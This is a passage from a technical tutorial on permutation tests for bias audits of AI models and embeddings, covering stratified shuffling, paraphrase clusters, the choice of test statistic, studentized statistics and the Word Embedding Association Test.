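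In their second study, Young and Matthews averaged the differences within each case and flipped one sign per case. With six cases, the p-value cannot fall below 0.031. They were comparing seven groups, and their correction for multiple tests required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so they would have needed at least nine cases to find a significant result. They therefore relied mainly on 50 cases written by a clinician for an earlier data set. Six comparisons on those cases remained significant after correction within a single model, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across all of them.

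When a design allows few rearrangements, an auditor can rely less on the p-value. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a minimum effect size in advance and, in such cases, uses the permutation test only as corroboration.

### Groups that differ in qualifications

When the groups consist of real applicants, who may differ in qualifications, shuffling all the labels tests a very demanding null hypothesis, which DiCiccio and colleagues state as the features the model uses and the true outcomes having the same joint distribution in both groups. The model will perform equally well for both groups if this hypothesis is true, but the test may reject it simply because the groups have different features, even though the model would treat two people with the same features alike.

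An auditor can narrow the hypothesis by shuffling within strata, meaning sets of applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the eight scores belong to real applicants, and only the four who scored 81, 78, 77 and 75 have long experience. Group A has three of the experienced applicants (81, 78 and 75) and one of the inexperienced (72). Shuffling only within each level of experience always leaves group A with three experienced applicants and one inexperienced. There are four ways to label each stratum, so there are 16 possible labelings in all.

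The 16 gaps average 3 points rather than zero because group A has more experience in every shuffle. The observed gap of 3.5 points is half a point from that average. Fourteen of the 16 gaps are at least that far from the average, so the p-value is 14/16, or 0.875. Most of the original gap reflects the difference in experience.

This shuffle tests whether applicants with the same experience receive scores from the same distribution in both groups. It does not show whether the model should give experience so much weight, or why group B has less of it. The choice of strata can also hide bias. If a prejudiced manager gave group B low performance ratings, shuffling within levels of that rating would treat the resulting gap in ratings as a legitimate difference. Applicants within a broad stratum may still differ in qualifications, while a very narrow stratum may contain only one group, so shuffling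 its labels changes nothing.

Young and Matthews also used strata, but to test whether invalid answers were more common for some groups of patients. In their second study, 70 of the 58,080 answers were invalid. They shuffled these failures among the eight patient identities only within the same case and repetition, so that a difficult case that made the model fail for everyone could not look like an effect of race or sex. Among the six sets of answers with at least three failures, the smallest p-value was 0.28, but with so few failures the test could have detected only a large imbalance.

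For models that make yes-or-no predictions, DiCiccio and colleagues describe shuffling the group labels separately among people whose true outcome was positive and among those whose true outcome was negative. Each group's number of positive true outcomes stays the same.

A hypothetical hiring model recommends 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups. Group A has 60 qualified applicants out of 100, and group B has 30 out of 100, so the model recommends 58 people from group A and 34 from group B. Shuffling all 200 group labels gives a p-value of about 0.001 for this gap of 24 percentage points, even though the model's error rates are the same in both groups. Shuffling the labels separately among qualified and unqualified applicants keeps 60 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B. The gaps from these shuffles average exactly 24 points, so the observed gap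 is unremarkable.

The null hypothesis is that qualified people have the same distribution of features in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. The groups can differ in how many qualified people they have, and the false alarm guarantee remains exact. But the hypothesis still requires more than equal error rates. For example, if qualified people in group B more often took unusual career paths, the test could reject the hypothesis even when the model turned down the same share of qualified people in each group. DiCiccio and colleagues propose a different test statistic for this problem and examine it in simulations.

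The method also depends on the recorded outcomes. An employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed, and a biased record of who was "qualified" would bias the test.

### Paraphrases shared by every respondent

Small changes of wording can alter a model's answers. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotype statements in five equivalent wordings, and the model's choice varied across the wordings in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of this variation would have occurred without rewording, since models also change their answers when the same question is repeated. When each combination was limited to three answers, the choice varied in 10.5% of combinations across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical calls.

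Auditors therefore often use several paraphrases, but this creates a new kind of cluster. Helm and Priebe (2026) studied it in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, using an example from market research, where companies have language models play consumers. They created 100 personas, each with an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Ten models played each persona, read a message from a customer who wanted to buy either sneakers or boots, and answered whether the persona would be interested in the product. The sneaker message had 50 paraphrases and the boot message had 25, and each model answered every question 20 times.

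Helm and Priebe measured false alarms by splitting the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and testing whether the personas preferred one half to the other. Both halves describe the same product, so every rejection is a false alarm. They used two standard tests for paired data, treating each persona as one pair. The sign test counts how many personas prefer each half, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the preferences. At a nominal level of 5%, the rejection rates exceeded 80% in some configurations.

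Both tests assume that the personas' preferences are independent. But all 50 personas read the same wordings, so if one half happens to include a few that make a "yes" more likely, most of the personas will prefer the same half. The tests then treat one chance difference in wording as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Adding personas makes this worse. In the model-by-model results, the sign test's false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 32% with 10 personas. With 50 personas, it ranged from 31% to 72%, apart from one model that always answered yes.

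Treating the paraphrase as the unit solves this problem. Helm and Priebe pair the first wording of message A with the first wording of message B, the second with the second, and so on, then average each pair's difference in "yes" answers over all the personas. The test flips the signs of these averages. With 50 personas and ten pairs of wordings, its false alarm rate was between 2% and 8% across the nine models that did not always say yes, compared with 31% to 71% for the sign test. Each rate comes from 200 samples, so a range of 2% to 8% is about what a 5% test should give.

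Helm and Priebe also give a mathematical model and three theorems, which are less reliable than the experiment. In the model, the log-odds that persona i says yes to wording j of message A are

logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij,

where p_i is the persona's basic tendency to say yes, u_j is a shift that wording j causes in every persona, and ε_ij is a shift peculiar to one persona and one wording. The log-odds for message B are the same plus β, the true difference between the messages. A parameter ρ gives the share of the wording variation that all personas have in common. Its estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.48.

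The model as written gives both messages the same u_j and ε_ij. If β is zero, each persona is then equally likely to say yes to both, the wording shifts cancel, and the sign test is valid once the auditor sets ties aside. So the first theorem, which states that the sign test is invalid whenever ρ is above zero, does not follow. The false alarms in the sneaker experiment arose because the two halves contained different wordings, so a model of that experiment needs separate shifts for each message. With that change, the case for the permutation test still holds, because if the wordings of both messages vary in the same way, swapping the two wordings in a pair reverses the sign of their difference without changing its probability.

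The second theorem states that the permutation test's false alarm rate exactly equals the chosen level, whatever that level is. The rate is guaranteed only to be at most that level, because the number of sign patterns is finite. The third theorem states that power approaches 100% as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of paraphrases. This cannot be true at the 5% level with five or fewer paraphrases. With five pairs of wordings, the p-value is at least 2/32, or 0.0625, however many personas answer. With a single pair, flipping the sign leaves the size of the difference unchanged, so the p-value is always 1. The proof assumes that the threshold for significance is below the true effect, which requires at least six pairs at the 5% level.

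Even six may not be enough for the theorem to hold. If each message has its own wording shifts, adding personas will not average them out, because all personas share the same wordings. The reported power is consistent with this. For Mistral's 14B model with five pairs of wordings and five repetitions, power was 47% with 10 personas and 49% with 50.

But an exact two-sided test with five pairs could not have produced those two figures, because it can never give a significant result at the 5% level. A one-sided test could have, because its smallest p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. A test using a small number of random sign flips could have too, especially as the published formula leaves out the extra 1 that counts the actual labelling. Either way, the results for five paraphrases do not match the test as described, and the results for ten are better evidence.

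The limit at five comes partly from the pairing, but nothing connects the third sneaker wording with the third boot wording. If all ten wordings are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, the auditor can shuffle the labels among all of them, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, as with five résumés per group. Helm and Priebe's advice to spend a limited budget on more paraphrases before more repetitions does not depend on the faulty theorem.

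The same problem arises in hiring audits, with names in place of paraphrases and résumés in place of personas. If an auditor puts five group A names and five group B names on each of 1,000 résumés, one unusually well-liked group A name raises that group's average on every résumé. A sign-flip test with résumés as units treats this as up to 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling the group labels among the ten names avoids this error.

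### Whether the result extends to other names

A small p-value for ten names is evidence about those ten. It is evidence about other names only if the auditor drew the ten at random from a larger set and used the name as the unit of the test. The same applies to résumés, clinical cases and prompts. Young and Matthews describe the p-values from their first study as conditional on the six cases, so those p-values are not evidence about a seventh case.

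Researchers commit what psychologists call the "fixed-effect fallacy" when they treat a sample of stimuli as though no others existed and then draw general conclusions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to studies that take a single output as representative of what a prompt produces. *Channel-Specific Stimulus Sensitivity, Reliability, and Complementarity of Multimodal Wearable Sensing* avoided the fallacy by testing at the level of the stimulus. Participants wearing sensors watched twenty video clips of different types, and the researchers reduced the data to one average per clip and shuffled the type labels among the clips.

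Gao and colleagues drew names at random from published lists, with new draws for each pair of profiles, so their results describe the average gap over the names on those lists only. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender, on 12 profiles in each of three fields. They checked whether their results held when they left out each name and each profile in turn. This check can reveal dependence on a single name or profile, but not how the results would differ with another set of 40 names. They list the small numbers of names and profiles among the study's limits. Auditors also tend to choose names that signal a group strongly, so their results may not hold for applicants whose names signal it weakly.

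## Choosing the test statistic

Suppose the eight scores were labeled differently, with 70, 71, 77 and 81 in group A and 72, 74, 75 and 78 in group B. Both groups average 74.75, so the gap in means is zero and its p-value is 1. But group A has the highest score and the two lowest, and its standard deviation is 5.2 points, compared with 2.5 for group B. If the employer interviewed only candidates who scored at least 80, the only person interviewed would be from group A. A test that compares means would not detect this pattern, however many résumés the auditor collected.

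Under the sharp null, the limit on false alarms holds for any statistic the auditor fixes in advance. The statistic determines which real differences tend to produce a small p-value. The table shows the two-sided p-values of five statistics over all 70 divisions, for the original labels (72, 75, 78 and 81 in group A) and the equal-mean labels.

| Statistic compared between groups | Original labels | Equal-mean labels |
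|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.23 | 1 |
| Share of scores at or above a pass mark of 75 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Share of A–B pairs in which A scores higher | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Average distance from the overall mean | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Largest gap between the cumulative distributions | 0.77 | 0.77 |

None of these results is significant, but the ranking of the statistics by p-value depends on the labels. The average distance from the overall mean, which measures spread, has the highest p-value for the original labels and the lowest for the equal-mean labels. An auditor who tried all five statistics and reported the lowest p-value would have a false alarm rate above 5%, so auditors have to choose the statistic before seeing the scores, based on the kind of harm the audit is meant to find.

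### What each statistic can miss

A difference in means suits scores and salary estimates, but opposite effects can cancel out. If a name associated with group A raises a candidate's score for engineering jobs and lowers it equally for nursing jobs, the average gap is zero. In *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, Chung and Romano (2013) therefore regard the difference in means as a poor statistic for testing whether two distributions are identical. Tests on word embeddings also compare averages, but of similarities between words.

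A difference in rates suits yes-or-no decisions, but it misses score differences that don't change who passes. With a pass mark of 60, all eight candidates pass and the gap in rates is zero, although the groups' average scores differ by 3.5 points. The auditor also has to decide which rate to compare. Suppose half the applicants in each group are qualified. The model rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 10% in group B, and it accepts 10% of unqualified applicants in group A and 20% in group B. Its accuracy is 85% in both groups, so a test of accuracy finds no difference, even though qualified applicants in group A are twice as likely to be rejected as those in group B.

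Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, an audit method for clinical risk models, choose the rate according to the decision the score drives. For a sepsis alarm, they prioritize the share of missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because each hour of delayed treatment lowers the patient's chance of survival. A false alarm wastes staff time and may lead staff to ignore later ones.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a qualified applicant, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case. Auditors compute it within each group and compare the two values, but this comparison cannot detect a penalty that lowers every score in one group by the same amount. Suppose the two highest scorers in each group are the qualified ones, with scores of 78 and 81 in group A and 74 and 77 in group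 B. The model ranks both groups perfectly, so both AUCs are 1. With a pass mark of 78, however, both qualified candidates in group A pass and both in group B fail.

A correlation suits an attribute with many values, such as age, and measures how closely the output follows a straight line as the attribute changes. If a model makes its largest errors for the youngest and the oldest people, the correlation between age and error size can be zero. With only two groups, a correlation gives the same permutation p-value as the difference in means, because the two statistics differ only by a factor that shuffling doesn't change.

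Some statistics, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in the last row of the table, compare whole distributions. This statistic is the largest gap, across all possible pass marks, between the two groups' shares of scores at or below the mark. As Ritzwoller and colleagues explain, a test that uses it will detect any difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough, but it has low power against particular differences. Suppose a model gives a score of zero to 2% of the candidates in group B and otherwise scores both groups alike, with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 4. The zeros lower group B's mean by 1.5 points, which is about four standard errors with 1,000 candidates per group, so a test of means would almost certainly detect the gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would rise by only about 0.02, but it would need to reach about 0.06 to be significant.

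Comparing the full distributions of scores also doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. A model could give both groups the same distribution of scores, but base them on qualifications in group A and assign them at random in group B. Only a statistic that uses the true outcomes, such as an error rate or an AUC, would detect the difference.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test for an advantage to group A gives a p-value near 1 when the model strongly favours group B. Recent audits of language models show that an auditor could easily guess the direction wrong. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models' decisions on job applications, loans and medical cases, using names that signalled race and gender. In every hiring comparison that remained significant after correction, white men's names received the lowest scores. An auditor who tested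 only for an advantage to white men, the usual finding in older hiring studies, would have reported no significant gap.

A two-sided test allows for both directions, but most auditors also name the favoured group, and they can name the wrong one, which statisticians call a directional error. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who held that any two effects differ in some decimal place, so the useful question is whether the data show the direction of the difference. Auditors therefore need to check that the test controls directional errors as well as false alarms, which depends on the statistic.

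Absolute gaps and other statistics without a sign need only one tail, because a large value already covers both directions.

### Statistics that are positive by chance

If the names have no effect, the signed gap in means averages zero over the 70 divisions of the eight scores, but the absolute gap averages 2.2 points. An auditor who reports only an absolute gap of 3.5 points therefore makes the model look worse than the evidence warrants, because chance alone would produce most of that gap on average. Ranges, variances and the divergences used in some audits of image generators have the same problem. They can't be negative, so chance differences push their average above zero.

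The problem grows with more groups. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models refuse requests more often in some languages than in others. The requests asked for help that would shift power between the user and someone else, such as winning a promotion that displaces a superior. Each model answered 576 of them in eight languages, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The statistic was the range, meaning the highest refusal rate among the languages minus the lowest. The range is almost always above zero because the eight rates are rarely all equal.

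To find the range that chance would produce, Martorell and colleagues randomly reassigned the model's eight verdicts on each request to the eight languages. This keeps the number of refusals for each request the same, so a request that the model refuses in every language stays refused in every language. They repeated the shuffle 5,000 times for each model and recorded the range each time. The table shows five of the 22 models tested, with p-values adjusted for all 22 tests.

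| Model | Average range after shuffling (points) | Observed range (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.006 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.0 | 15.5 | below 0.001 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 3.5 | 20.0 | below 0.001 |

Twenty of the 22 models had a larger range than chance would explain. The average range after shuffling differs by model because it depends on how often a model's verdicts vary between languages. A range of 4 points would be unremarkable for MiniMax M3 but far larger than chance would explain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which rarely refuses.

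Subtracting the shuffled average from the observed range gives a poor estimate of the true range. The shuffled average is the range that chance alone produces when the languages do not differ at all. When they differ greatly, chance adds much less to the range, so the 16.5-point excess for Ling 3.0 Flash probably understates the true range.

A signed statistic tests for a bias that the models share. Averaged over the models, refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most 5 points for any type of request, because the models' biases mostly cancelled out. Grok 4.3 refused most often in English and least often in Chinese, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused most often in Chinese. An auditor who looked only for a language in which models generally refuse more would have missed nearly all of these differences, which matter to each model's users.

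Even with two conditions, dropping the sign creates a bias that depends on sample size. Martorell and colleagues also compared pairs of requests that differed only in the nationalities involved. If b requests change from acceptance to refusal and c change the other way, the signed measure is (b − c)/(b + c). With no real bias, its absolute value averages 0.375 for four changes and 0.08 for 100. Martorell and colleagues subtracted this expected value for each model. Swapping the US and China sides of a request then left an average excess of 0.14, while swapping two neutral countries left −0.004, close to the zero expected from a sound correction when there is no bias.

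Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries of differences across many groups share this upward bias, including the gap between the best and worst group that Microsoft's Fairlearn software uses. For the variance of performance across groups, they give the size of the bias exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

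If a model is 90% accurate for each of five groups and the auditor tests 50 people per group, the true variance between groups is zero. The sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.1/50 = 0.0018, so the groups will appear to differ with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, does not remove this upward bias in the measured variance, because every resample adds more sampling noise. On a census data set, the uncorrected measures showed significant disparities that disappeared once Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise.

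The baseline must also use the same statistic as the result. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same profile. They reported a ratio of about 2.4 and called it a substantial disparity. But for normally distributed noise, the range of six values averages 2.53 standard deviations and the difference between two values averages 1.13, so the ratio is about 2.25 even when the groups do not differ. In the final version, they use the same statistic for both and add a randomization test that responds to a consistent ordering of the groups. In two comparisons, the range exceeded the corrected baseline but the randomization test found no consistent ordering. In four hiring comparisons, the test found a consistent ordering but the range did not exceed the baseline. The consistent effect in those four was only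 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between calls.

Another unsigned statistic is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when the auditor changes the demographic description. A model that samples its answers will flip some decisions even if the description stays the same. *Instability Floors* (2026), on audits of clinical AI agents, points out that the increase in the flip rate over this baseline is only the square of the effect. If a model says yes with probability p under one description and q under the other, the flip rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average flip rate from repeating the same description is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and the difference between the two is (p − q)². A shift from 50% to 60% in the probability of a yes therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point, from 49% to 50%. The paper recommends a signed test on matched pairs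 to find the direction of a gap.

Picking the two most different groups and then testing only that pair has a similar effect. With six equally large groups, no real differences and roughly normal errors, the most different pair would be significant in an ordinary 5% test in about 37% of audits. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, tests the pair with the largest gap in this way. That gap was not significant, and correcting for the selection would only have raised the p-value. An auditor can make this correction by recording the largest gap among all pairs in every shuffle. Roy and colleagues similarly use the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates as their statistic, and they shuffle the labels separately among positive and negative cases.

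### Equal distributions and equal means

The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to the sharp null of identical distributions, but the conclusions in many audit reports are about a weak null, such as equal means. The equal-mean labels show that the weak null can hold when the sharp null is false, since groups with the same average can have very different spreads. Shuffling mixes these spreads together, which can make the null distribution too narrow or too wide for a test of means.

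Take a smaller group X with n_X outputs and a larger group Y with n_Y, and let r = n_X/n_Y. The statistic is

T = √n_X × (mean of X − mean of Y).

The factor √n_X keeps the formulas simple and has no effect on the p-value. The variance of a sample mean is the variance of the outputs divided by their number, so the true variance of T is

var X + r var Y.

After shuffling, both groups draw from the same pool. If the means are equal, the variance of the pool is the average of the two variances, weighted by group size, which is (r var X + var Y)/(1 + r). The variance of T is now 1 + r times that of the pool, or

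r var X + var Y.

The factor r multiplies a different variance in each formula. The two formulas agree if the groups are equally large or equally variable. Otherwise they differ, however much data the auditor collects. The table shows large-sample results for a test at the 5% level when the means are equal and X is a quarter of the size of Y.

| Standard deviation of X | Standard deviation of Y | True variance of T | Variance after shuffling | Share of audits that reject |
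|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.25 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.4% |

In the first row, the cutoff from the shuffles is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. The true standard deviation of T is √4.25 = 2.06, so the cutoff is only 1.34 standard deviations from zero, and |T| exceeds it 18% of the time. If the model very slightly favoured Y, almost 9% of audits would wrongly report a significant advantage for X, compared with at most 2.5% for a valid test.

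In the second row, the cutoff is 2.86 true standard deviations from zero, so a gap that a well-calibrated test would detect 80% of the time is significant in only 48% of audits. A non-significant result is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The test loses power in this way whenever the smaller group has the less variable outputs, and the auditor can't tell from the p-value that this has happened.

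The problem can be mild or severe in real data. Ritzwoller and colleagues shifted the logarithms of men's and women's earnings in US survey data so that both averaged zero, then drew samples of 100 workers. The variance of log earnings was 0.531 for men and 0.392 for women. For a sample of 20 men and 80 women, the formulas give a false rejection rate of about 7%. When the researchers cut the women's variance to a third of its original value, the formulas give 18% for the same group sizes.

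Whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on what the auditor concludes from it. Suppose the auditor assigned names at random, and group X names made the scores more variable without changing their mean. The names affect the scores, so the auditor is right to reject the sharp null. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model gives one group higher scores on average.

An auditor who controls the design can avoid the problem for means by making the groups the same size, but this does not work for every statistic. Chung and Romano tested medians on two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 401 observations in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level still rejected 22.5% of the time.

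### Dividing the gap by its standard error

The usual remedy is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error. The name comes from "Student", the pen name of the statistician William Gosset. For a difference in means, the studentized statistic is

S = (mean of X − mean of Y) / √(s_X²/n_X + s_Y²/n_Y),

where s_X and s_Y are the standard deviations within each group. The auditor recomputes both the gap and the standard error in every shuffle.

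For the original labels, the variances are 15 in group A and 10 in group B, so the standard error is √(15/4 + 10/4) = 2.5 points and S is 3.5/2.5 = 1.4. The p-value is still 16/70. When the groups are the same size and the set of scores is fixed, a larger gap between the groups always leaves less variation within them, so S ranks the 70 divisions in the same order as the plain gap. Studentizing a difference in means changes the result only when the groups differ in size.

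Chung and Romano proved that dividing the gap by an estimate of its spread restores the test's validity in large samples, for means, medians and many other summaries. The denominator estimates the gap's true spread when calculated with the actual labels, and the spread that shuffling creates when calculated with shuffled labels. After this division, both distributions approach a standard normal distribution as the sample grows, so they have the same cutoffs of about −1.96 and 1.96 at the 5% level. If the sharp null is true, the false positive rate is also at most 5% in small samples, because the proof of that limit works for any statistic.

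Under the weak null, studentizing does not guarantee the correct rejection rate in small samples. In Chung and Romano's simulation of medians, it lowered the rejection rate from 22.5% to 5.3% with 401 observations per group, but only from 15.2% to 14.6% with 13 observations in one group and 21 in the other. When the test compares error rates, the estimated standard error can also be zero if the model makes no errors in a small sample, which leaves S undefined.

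The largest of several gaps needs a different correction, because dividing it by a single standard error does not give it a standard normal distribution. *Prepivoted Permutation Tests* (Fogarty, 2021) proposes a general method for such statistics. The auditor takes a large-sample method that gives a valid p-value for the weak null, applies it to the actual labels and to every shuffle, and uses one minus that p-value as the test statistic. The test then keeps the exact guarantee for identical distributions and the large-sample guarantee for equal summaries. It takes more computing time, since the auditor has to repeat the large-sample method for every shuffle.

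### Simulations of error rates and correlations

DiCiccio and colleagues applied studentizing to fairness metrics and tested it on simulated data in which they knew whether the model was fair. In one simulation, each group had 200 people. The true outcome was positive for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the classifier was right 90% of the time for everyone, so the false negative rate was 10% in both groups. A permutation test that shuffled all the group labels and compared the plain difference in false negative rates rejected the true null hypothesis in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations, at a nominal level of 5%. The studentized version rejected it in 4.9%. A basic bootstrap, which also uses the plain difference, rejected it in 10.8%.

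A rough calculation explains the 12.2%. Only people with a positive outcome count towards a false negative rate, about 160 in group A and 40 in group B. The standard error of the gap is therefore

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/160 + 1/40)) = 0.053.

Shuffling spreads the 200 positive cases evenly, with about 100 in each group, and the standard error falls to

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.042.

The cutoff from the shuffles is 1.96 × 0.042 = 0.083, which is 1.57 true standard errors. A normal variable is at least that far from zero 11.7% of the time.

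Shuffling the labels only among people with positive outcomes also solves this problem, because it keeps 160 of them in one group and 40 in the other. Each of these people is either a false negative or not, so if the groups have equal false negative rates, their error distributions are identical. The sharp and weak nulls therefore coincide, and the 5% limit holds exactly. This is not true for the AUC, which depends on the full range of scores. Two groups can have the same AUC but different score distributions, so DiCiccio and colleagues studentize the AUC using DeLong's method, a standard variance formula.

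They also examined FairTest, an open-source package that runs a permutation test on the plain correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors. In their first example, the attribute x is spread evenly between almost 0 and 1, like a rescaled age, and the error is random noise divided by x². Errors are as likely to be positive as negative at every age, so the true correlation is zero, but their standard deviation is 100 times as large at x = 0.1 as at x = 1. FairTest's method rejected the hypothesis of no correlation in 75% of simulations, while the same test with a studentized correlation rejected it in 4.3%. The largest errors occur at the youngest ages, where they influence the correlation most. Shuffling spreads those errors across all ages, so the shuffled correlations are too small.

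In the second example, the test has the opposite problem and rejects too rarely. The attribute starts at 1 and has a long upper tail, and the errors follow the same formula. The errors shrink as the attribute grows, so a test of independence should reject often. FairTest's method rejected in 1% of simulations, less often than the 5% expected if the attribute and the errors were unrelated. The largest errors occur at attribute values just above 1, and shuffling moves some of them into the long tail, where they have more influence on the correlation. This makes the shuffled correlations too large. A variance calculation like the one for the false negative rates predicts a rejection rate of about 1.3%.

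In that example, the studentized test rejected in 5% of simulations, as often as a test that did not use the data would. A correlation measures whether the average error rises or falls with the attribute, and here the average error is zero at every value of the attribute. To detect the relationship, the auditor would need another statistic, such as the correlation between the attribute and the absolute error.

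Code that copies the p-value line from Algorithm 1 in the paper by DiCiccio and colleagues will give wrong p-values. The line counts the shuffles whose statistic is smaller than the observed one, which is the wrong tail, and it doesn't divide by the number of shuffles. For the eight scores and all 70 divisions, it would give a "p-value" of 62. Dividing by 70 gives 0.89, but the correct one-sided value is 8/70, or 0.11. The line is probably a misprint, because elsewhere DiCiccio and colleagues reject when the observed gap is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps. Simulations of a fair model might not expose the wrong tail, because both tails are about equally likely when there is no gap. For a two-sided test with m random shuffles, the p-value is still given by the usual formula, (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b is the number of shuffles in which |S| is at least as large as observed.

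Their software for large data sets also estimates the standard error of the observed gap by bootstrapping, but divides all the shuffled gaps by their common standard deviation to avoid a separate bootstrap for each shuffle. The two methods give similar results in large samples. But the exact guarantee under the sharp null requires the same calculation for the actual labels and every shuffle, so with small groups the auditor should recompute the standard error for each shuffle.

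## Association tests on word, sentence and image embeddings

A group gap can also appear in a model's embeddings, before the model makes any decision. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word, sentence or image. Items with similar contexts or contents usually have similar vectors. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how alike they are. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

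### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known label-shuffling test for bias is based on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In that experiment, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are quicker at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round, and psychologists treat the time difference as a measure of association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction times with cosine similarities to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which they described in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017.

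The test uses four lists of words. X and Y are equally long lists of target words, such as eight male and eight female first names. A and B are lists of attribute words, such as eight words about careers and eight about family. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = (mean similarity of w to the words in A) − (mean similarity of w to the words in B).

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size is

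d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y).

To build the null distribution, the auditor pools the target words and splits them in half in every possible way. With eight words per list, there are 12,870 splits. The one-sided p-value is the share of splits whose statistic exceeds that of the original lists. Caliskan and colleagues describe this as permuting the attribute words, but their formula splits the target words. The later versions for sentences and images also split the targets.

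Each target word is a stimulus, its list is its group label, and s(w) is the output. The attribute words, the embedding and its training text stay fixed.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on GloVe, a ready-made embedding trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. All ten results were significant at the 5% level and in the expected direction. The table shows five of them, with the p-values rounded up as published.

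| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words per target list | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Math, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Mental, physical diseases | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |

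A significant result is evidence only of a difference between the two sets of names. Both sets could be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, one more so than the other, and the effect size d could be the same as if one set were closer to the pleasant words and the other to the unpleasant ones.

The scores correlate with data from outside the embedding. In a related analysis of 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's association with female words and the percentage of its US workers who were women.

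### Words as the subjects

Psychologists calculate the p-value of an Implicit Association Test from differences between people. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first version of the *Science* article, explain that they cannot observe variation between subjects or trials in an embedding, so their p-values have an "entirely different" meaning from the human ones. For the racial names test, the *Science* article reports a p-value of 10⁻⁵ for the original study of 26 people and 10⁻⁸ for the embedding test with 64 names. The smaller p-value does not show that the embedding is more biased than the people, or that its bias is more certain.

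The number of words determines how large an effect chance can produce. Let S be the standard deviation of all 2n association scores, with n words per list. The mean of a randomly chosen half varies around the overall mean with a variance of S²/2n. The gap between the two halves is twice that half's distance from the overall mean, so the variance of the gap is 4 × S²/2n = 2S²/n. Since d is the gap divided by S, and S is the same in every division, d has a standard deviation under shuffling of

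√(2/n).

With eight words per list, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the effect of 1.06 for math and arts is 2.12 standard deviations above zero. On a normal curve, that gives a p-value of 0.017, close to the published 0.018.

An effect size can be misleading when reported without a p-value or the number of words. By a common convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large, but with eight words per list, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The 3.5-point gap in the résumé audit, with four résumés per group, has an effect size of 0.93 and a two-sided p-value of 0.23.

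Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, criticise WEAT and a similar measure. They simulated data with no bias and obtained results similar to those that researchers had reported as bias. They also object that the significance calculations treat each s(w) as raw data, although it is already a mean over the attribute words.

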